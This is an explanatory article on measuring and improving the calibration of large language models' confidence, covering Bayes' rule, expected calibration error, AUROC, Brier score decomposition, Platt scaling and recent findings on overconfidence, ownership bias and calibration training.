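# Calibrated confidence from large language models by Bayesian inference over their outputs

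## Confidence, Bayes' rule and the measurement of calibration

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Confidence estimation therefore gives each answer a number between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. These numbers are useful only if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Statisticians call this calibration, and weather forecasters were measuring it decades before language models existed.

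If two models each get 90% of questions right but only one gives low confidence to its mistakes, that model is much more useful because its user knows which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make this point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. Researchers who measure calibration tend to find overconfidence. The eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

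One family of methods for correcting a language model's confidence scores treats the model's outputs as evidence about whether its answer is right, much as a test result is evidence about a disease. These methods use Bayes' rule to turn that evidence into a probability. To judge them, we need to know something about what the raw scores measure, and we need a way to evaluate the resulting probabilities.

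### Three raw signals

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually produced gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The token probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for long texts, so researchers usually take the geometric mean per token instead. For multiple-choice questions, a shortcut is to read off the probability of each option at the first token of the answer, as *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) does for biomedical questions.

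Token probability measures how likely the model was to write a text given everything before it, not how likely the text is to be true. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) show in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that the two can differ widely when a model reasons step by step before answering. The final number follows almost automatically from the reasoning, so its token probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning went wrong earlier. Averaging over the whole chain of reasoning brought the probabilities closer to observed accuracy in all fifteen of their pairings of model and dataset. A correct answer can also have a low token probability because there are many ways to phrase it.

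The user can avoid the phrasing problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and comparing the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Both versions of the method need token probabilities, which a user who sees only text does not have.

Verbalised confidence is a number that the model writes when prompted, so obtaining it requires only the model's text output. It is harder to determine what the number measures, because the model generates it like any other text and some numerals are more common than others in training data. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an integer from 0 to 100 across three question sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 42.1%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

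The format of the request also matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as an integer, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing when a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses two. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247, which suggests that the three formats don't all measure the same thing. The models also chose to pass on more than a quarter of the questions for which they had written 90 or higher. Models of this size, at most 7 billion parameters, are a poor guide to the best current ones, but the result is a good reason to check a stated number from a single prompt before trusting it.

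The remaining signal comes from asking the same question more than once. Models normally generate text with some randomness, set by a parameter called temperature, so their answers can differ. Self-consistency means sampling several answers, taking the most frequent one, and using its share as the confidence. The biomedical study uses a similar method, drawing five samples and counting how many match the answer the model gives without randomness. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, and semantic entropy measures how spread out they are over those groups.

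The share of agreeing samples measures how concentrated the model's answers are. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in eight samples out of ten gets a share of 0.8, even though the answer is wrong. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance that one particular answer is correct from the rate at which the model would answer the question correctly over endless attempts. If the model gets a question right on 70% of attempts, a confidence of 0.7 matches that rate exactly, but its expected squared error against single attempts is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that this error exceeds the squared error against the rate by the variance of correctness across attempts, here 0.7 × 0.3. Repeated sampling gives information about the rate, but it only counts how often each answer appears, and only an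 outside check can establish whether the most frequent answer is right.

So the three signals measure different things, and the data bear this out: Ghosh and colleagues found raw stated confidence nearly uncorrelated with agreement among samples. That is bad news for anyone who treats the signals as interchangeable. It might be good news for anyone who wants to combine them, because a second signal that merely repeated the first would add nothing. (It might also mean that one of them is mostly noise.)

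### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.75 is the same as 3 to 1. For the hypothesis that an answer is correct, the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | correct) / P(evidence | wrong)

The prior odds are the odds that the answer is correct before we see the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same odds after we see it. The two probabilities on the right are likelihoods. They measure how often this evidence appears when the answer is correct and when it is wrong, and they affect the posterior odds only through their ratio.

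Here is a small example. A model answers 100 questions and attaches one of two confidences to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 0.60 |
| All | 100 | 69 | 31 | 0.69 |

The prior odds that an answer is right are 69 to 31, or about 2.23. Of the 69 right answers, 45 had a confidence of 0.9, which gives a likelihood of 0.652. Of the 31 wrong answers, 15 had that confidence, which gives a likelihood of 0.484. The likelihood ratio is 1.35, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. For an answer with a confidence of 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.67, which lowers the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 0.60.

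This calculation used the number 0.9 only as a label, so the posterior would have been the same if the model had written an unrelated word instead on the same 60 questions.

The table gives 45 out of 60 directly, so the rule becomes useful when there is more evidence than the table covers. Suppose unanimous agreement among samples is twice as common for right answers as for wrong ones. An answer with both a stated confidence of 0.9 and unanimous samples then has odds of 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. This step assumes that the two signals are independent once we know whether the answer is right, which is a strong assumption for signals from a single model. If one misconception produces both the high stated confidence and the unanimous samples, multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice, and the correct probability is closer to 0.75.

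### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

In the example, the answers at 0.6 meet this condition and the answers at 0.9 miss it by 0.15. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

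Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to a single number. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

For the example this is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.09.

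Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 possible pairs. In 720 of them the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, in 360 the values are reversed, and the other 1,059 are ties. AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5)/2,139 = 0.58, barely better than chance. For comparison, Dai and Wang measured 0.88 for GPT-5.2's stated confidence and 0.74 for Qwen3-30B's.

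AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model had written 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, its AUROC would still be 0.58, but its calibration would be much worse.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model whose confidence is always 0.5 scores 0.25. In the example, each of the 45 right answers at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.6, each of the 24 right answers adds 0.16 and each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.36. The total over the 100 answers is 22.2, so the score is 0.222.

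Both calibration and discrimination affect this number, and a short derivation, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, shows how. Take a group of answers with confidence p, of which a share q is right. Their average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and a little algebra turns this into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one.

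The other term, q(1 − q), is the scatter of outcomes left inside the group. Write w for a group's share of all answers and r for the overall share that is right. Averaging the leftover scatter over the groups gives r(1 − r) − Σ w(q − r)²: the scatter of the whole set, minus whatever the grouping explains. Putting the pieces together:

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is a misleading name because the term measures error, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination and is higher when the groups differ more in how often they are right. Uncertainty depends only on r. The example gives 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222.

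Nearly all of the Brier score is uncertainty, which no method of assigning confidence can change once the answers are fixed. Comparing raw scores between an easy and a hard question set therefore means very little. This model's overconfidence worsens its score by 0.0135, while its ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones improves it by only 0.0054, so its confidences make the score worse overall.

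### A constant that beats the model

Replacing the model's confidences with 0.69 for every answer would improve both the ECE and the Brier score. Exactly 69% of the answers are right, so the ECE would be 0. Reliability and resolution would also be 0, and the Brier score would fall from 0.222 to 0.2139. But the AUROC would be 0.5, because a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

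A reader with time to check 40 answers could check the ones marked 0.6 and would find 16 errors. If every answer had the same confidence, the reader would have to pick 40 at random and would expect to find 12.4.

A better repair keeps the two groups but lowers one label from 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves the other at 0.6. ECE is again 0, AUROC stays at 0.58, and the Brier score falls to 0.2085. The Brier score therefore ranks this repair above the constant, as it should, while ECE does not distinguish them. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a trick for classifiers that is similar to the constant, replacing every top probability with the average accuracy, and calls it "absurd".

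Real confidence signals can come close to assigning every answer the base rate, the overall share of right answers. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on the same 842 questions, after fitting a correction to each signal. The models got only 28% of these questions right, and the corrected stated confidences bunched near that rate. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Choosing by ECE alone would have favored the less informative signal.

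The constant forecast is also a good minimum standard. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for probabilities on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question text. On the more recent questions, always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which is worse than the constant forecast.

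Their breakdown for Claude Opus also shows calibration improving while discrimination got worse. From the older events to the recent ones, the reliability error fell from 0.023 to 0.012, but resolution also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034, so the probabilities became less informative. Reporting only the calibration error would have hidden this loss.

### Platt scaling

Relabelling 0.9 as 0.75 works when a model uses two values. For a signal with many values, the standard tool is Platt scaling, a correction with two parameters. It converts the confidence c to log-odds, z = ln(c/(1 − c)), stretches and shifts them, and converts back:

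corrected confidence = σ(a·z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The user chooses a and b to fit past answers whose correctness is known, without changing the model. In the example, 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20 and 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41. The best fit is a = 0.39 and b = 0.25, which changes 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. The fit is exact only because there are two parameters and two groups.

Fixing b at 0 gives temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as the special case of Platt scaling without a shift. It is less flexible because only a can be adjusted. Setting a = 0.5 also lowers 0.9 to 0.75, but it lowers 0.6, which was already correct, to 0.55.

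Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers when a is positive, so it can improve calibration but cannot change AUROC. If a is negative, the order is reversed. Ma and colleagues got a = −0.30 when they fitted Qwen3-4B's true-or-false score on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. The model answered 94% of those problems correctly, so there were probably too few errors to learn from.

Platt scaling also has a Bayesian interpretation. By Bayes' rule, the posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. Platt scaling fits a straight line to that sum. The slope a reflects how much evidence a given difference in confidence provides, and the shift b accounts for the base rate of the questions that supplied the data.

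### Bins, sample size and new questions

ECE depends on the model, the set of questions and the binning scheme. Dai and Wang computed it several ways from the same GPT-5.2 answers and confidences on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. It was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it was 0.051, half the highest figure.

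Wide bins can make a model look better calibrated than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose that 30 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been right, instead of 24. Both groups would then be 75% right, with the group at 0.6 underconfident by 0.15 and the other overconfident by 0.15. In separate bins, they give an ECE of 0.15. Bins of width one half would put them together, with an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.75, for an ECE of 0.03. Splitting a bin can raise ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin to the usual ten for claims of exactly 1.0, so that these are not averaged with claims of 0.93.

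Narrower bins hold fewer answers, so chance has a larger effect on the accuracy measured in each. Because ECE takes absolute values, chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. If a model's confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 are exactly right, a sample of 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6 has an expected ECE of about 0.04 from chance alone. With 10,000 answers in the same proportions, it would be about 0.004. An ECE of 0.09 on 100 answers is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, but the overconfidence at 0.9 in the running example is too large to be due to chance. The model got 45 of those 60 answers right, whereas a true 0.9 would produce 54, give or take two or three.

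*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows this instability by drawing 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from a dataset of 771 items. ECE varied much more between subsets of 50 than between subsets of 500. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the estimate of a squared version of the binned error is biased, and that the bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. An estimate that uses fifteen bins on a test of 100 questions is likely to be unreliable.

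The difficulty of the questions affects ECE even more than the binning does. Ma and colleagues found that the answer-token probabilities of Qwen3-8B-Thinking had an ECE of 0.042 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.190 on a harder counterpart called GSMHard. The model's accuracies were 0.958 and 0.810, so in both cases the ECE is exactly one minus the accuracy. The confidence was 1 throughout, and the ECE was lower on GSM8K only because its questions were easier.

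Bayes' rule explains why a correction from one set of questions can fail on another. Suppose the model from the running example gets only 30% of a harder set right. Suppose also, generously, that its confidence still separates right from wrong answers as well as before, so that a confidence of 0.9 remains 1.35 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The prior odds are now 3 to 7, so the posterior odds are 0.58 and the probability is 0.37. The Platt correction from the easier questions would still return 0.75, because b reflects the base rate of those questions.

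All such corrections assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the questions used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution. Ma and colleagues tested temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve instead of a line, on questions from a different distribution. They used the answer-token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 82% of GSM8K right and 35% of GSMHard. Corrections fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.083 and 0.209 respectively. Corrections fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.213 and 0.189, presumably because a correction learned where most answers are wrong lowers confidence far too much where most are right. Moving a correction between models was riskier still. Temperature scaling fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same questions by 0.658.

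A correction that no longer fits can be fixed with some labelled answers from the new set; in Ma and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression brought large improvements with as few as 50. Losing discrimination is worse, because rescaling changes the confidence values but can't repair a nearly random ranking. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* reports an AUROC of about 0.5, equivalent to random ranking, on biomedical questions much harder than the original ones. This result counts against the hope of some researchers that the ranking of answers survives a change of domain even when calibration does not.

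## How far current models' own confidence is from their accuracy

Michael and colleagues found that models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy overall, but calibration could differ greatly between tasks. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.05 on science trivia and 0.50 on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers prompted each model for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability for every option.

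The table averages their per-model results.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE, reasoning models | ECE, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| HaluEval | Judging a given answer | 69% | 52% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 61% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
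| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The models were overconfident on the first four sets and underconfident on the last two. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The usual explanation, which Michael and colleagues adopt, is that confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. The nine-point average overconfidence therefore depends on the mix of questions, and subtracting nine points from every confidence would make calibration worse on reading comprehension.

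The logic puzzles split the models into two groups. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and both Gemini models solved about 96% of them with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% with an average confidence of 78%. Both Claude reasoning models were in the weaker group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counts as a chat model here, was in the stronger one. Good calibration on these puzzles went with being able to solve them, whatever the model's label. (Only 86 of the 230 puzzles remained after the researchers dropped every question that some model had failed to answer in a usable format.)

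Some of the good calibration results may be partly luck. GPT-o3's average confidence stayed between 76% and 83% on the trivia, puzzles and reading questions, while its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. Its ECE was 0.04 on BoolQ, where its accuracy happened to be close to its usual confidence, and 0.22 on SAT-EN, where it answered nearly every question correctly.

HaluEval instead measures a model's confidence in answers it didn't write. The prompt presents each answer as the model's own earlier one and asks how likely it is to be correct. About half of the answers are deliberately false. Across all the answers, Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, while GPT-o3's averaged 54%, with an ECE of only 0.02.

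### LifeEval

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

US life tables then give the exact probability. Let q(i) be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and let S(i) be the chance of surviving to age i from the age in the prompt. For a guess g and a margin of r years,

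P(guess is within r years) = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over ages i from g − r to g + r.

Each stated confidence therefore has a known probability to match, whereas an ordinary question gives only a right or wrong outcome.

The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time. Ten of the eleven models succeeded 53% to 55% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 48%. Most models guessed about equally well but differed in their confidence. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, close to their success rate of 54.2%. The chat models' average confidence was 66.5%, with a success rate of 52.8%, and Claude Haiku 3's was 80%, with a success rate of 53%.

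The hard-easy effect also appeared within this task. For guesses that had to be within a year of the right answer, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. To measure the effect for each model, Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, defined as one minus the best achievable probability. For a model that guesses nearly as well as possible, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls one-for-one as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05, and Claude Haiku 3's was almost exactly 1.

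Reasoning models also used more of the values on the scale. About 61% of their confidences were multiples of five percentage points, compared with 91% for the chat models. The correlation between confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the responses for this. It found clear use of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, 72% of DeepSeek-R1's and half of GPT-o3's, but almost none in those of the two Claude reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 questions where there was no sign of memorised values, so good calibration on this task doesn't require them.

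LifeEval is also a favorable test because the prompt shows how hard the question is. Guessing an age at death to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within twenty. Trivia questions rarely show their difficulty this way, which may be why reasoning models had almost no advantage on SciQ.

### Newer models

The newest models' confidence can be informative even on a very hard task. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name a text's author without a list of candidates or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine learning conference. When it stated a confidence of 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time. This suggests good discrimination but doesn't establish calibration, because the group includes every confidence from 25% to 100%. Models' statements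 about which authors they knew also predicted which ones they would recognise. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by authors it said it did not know at all.

Stated confidence was much less useful on open mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then state a probability for each. Those probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the model settled 10.3% of the conjectures.

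The method of selection must account for some of this gap. A model that picks the problems where its estimate is highest will tend to pick those where the estimate is too high. But the individual probabilities added very little either. If the model had given 0.617 for every problem, its Brier score would have been 0.357, and its actual score was 0.351. Giving 0.103 every time would have scored 0.092. (No stated probability was supposed to be below 0.5, which left little room for useful variation.)

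On more ordinary benchmarks, current models' calibration is closer to that of the older models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, higher confidence usually went with higher accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, all eight models were overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 points for Sonnet 5 and 59.6 points for the worst model.

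A model's average confidence can also change a lot between tasks, even when its confidence in individual answers barely predicts which are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on matching answers to their authors' ages. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 62% and had no detectable correlation with whether it was right. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidences in that test, but in one condition only 13 of its 20 answers with confidences in the 80s were right.

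Small models can be severely overconfident, and their confidence can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a deployed on-device model on factual questions. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, with an ECE of 0.701, and its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than random ranking.

### Two findings from 2023

Research from 2023 can seem to disagree about how good verbalised confidence is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, in models trained on human feedback, verbalised confidence was better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which were estimated from ten sampled answers if the model did not reveal them. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE over its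 eight datasets was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4, and GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.63.

Both can be true because Tian and colleagues compared two signals, and the better of the two can still be poor. They also mainly measured calibration, and a model that is usually right can score well on that by consistently giving high confidence. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning answered 93.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems correctly and gave a confidence of 100% every time. Its ECE was 0.064, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

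The prompts differed too. Tian and colleagues' prompt asked for several guesses and a probability for each. When Xiong and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5, the average ECE was 0.178, compared with 0.250 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one answer.

Later work supports the 2023 comparison only in some settings. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in most comparisons for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, but those models reasoned before answering, which pushes the token probability of the final answer towards 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the reverse for six open models on MMLU. After the models were trained as chat assistants, their answer-token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.22, while their stated percentages had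 ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71. The two tests differed slightly, because the models had to state a percentage for each of the four options separately, including the three wrong ones.

### Instruction tuning and the model's own answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This stage, called instruction tuning, usually involves human ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how instruction tuning affects calibration by testing each model before tuning, after tuning with the same plain prompt, and after tuning with the usual chat format. They took each model's confidence from the token probabilities of the answer options.

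Instruction tuning raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19, and adding the chat format raised it to 0.22. Accuracy rose from 68% to 72% and then 73%. The models were quite well calibrated before tuning, and tuning caused most of the increase in calibration error. One possible reason, which the paper takes from earlier research, is that the reward models used in this training, which score responses in place of human raters, tend to give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct.

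In the second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed one of a question's answer options either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points for the true-or-false method, 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal labels such as "high". They call this effect ownership bias.

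The size of the effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3-30B and 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B. In GPT-5.2 it was 11 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The effect might help explain the high confidences on HaluEval, where the prompt attributes every answer to the model, but nobody has tested that.

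Only one of the four options in a multiple-choice question can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, its average confidences added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When they appeared in the user's message, the total was between 135% and 243%, which is closer to 100% but still too high.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. On MMLU this lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. But three out of four options in that test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have looked like an improvement. Their results on questions without listed options are more convincing. The ECE of stated percentages fell by 0.15 on an open-ended version of MMLU and by 0.08 on GSM8K, though it barely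 changed on GSM8K for the larger Qwen and Gemma models. The prompts for stated percentages also changed "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may account for part of the effect.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, looked for the source of overconfidence in attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They studied three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, learning a scaling factor for each head's output and using these factors to find heads that support confident wrong answers. Switching off typically six to eight heads improved calibration on multiple-choice questions while roughly preserving accuracy. This is weak evidence about what causes overconfidence, because the method also switches off heads that contribute nothing to confident right answers.

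### Why rewards for calibration don't fully work

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied why rewarding a model for accurate confidence during training achieves less than it should. They sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was mostly high even when the answer was wrong.

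They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second part is the squared error that the Brier score averages, so for a given answer the best policy is to state the true probability of being right. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had moved between a few favored values without learning which answers deserved lower ones.

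The explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. For a simplified model that chooses among fixed confidence values, Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for each value is

(probability of choosing the value) × (its expected reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model answers 30% of problems of some type correctly, but states a confidence of 0.95 on 99% of its attempts and 0.3 on the other 1%. The training signal towards 0.3 is then about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. Training corrects the model's confidence very slowly because the model rarely outputs the correct value.

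Wang and colleagues compared results on two mathematics tests after training. The share of problems solved at the first attempt was 39.1% lower on the harder test, MinervaMath, than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question with a 40% success rate, right answers got a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target across all 50 responses was 0.4. They then trained the model on an equal number of responses for each target value.

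With this step, the ECE after reinforcement learning fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions unlike the training data. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the general questions. The step helped with all five reinforcement learning methods tested, which supports the paper's account of the problem. But discrimination improved much less outside mathematics. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning nearly halved the ECE on the general questions but reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

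### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

These results don't show what a model learns when it learns to be calibrated. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The test questions came from topics left out of the training data.

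Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, confidence read from the network's internal state had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison somewhat favors training because the researchers also changed how they obtained the confidence, but the improvement appeared in every model and dataset.

Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or something that usually goes with it. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

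output consistency = 1 − H/ln(M),

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of their probabilities. If all options are equally likely, consistency is 0. If one option has all the probability, it is 1.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its output consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. Confidence that follows consistency will be equally high in both cases.

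On medical questions from new topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

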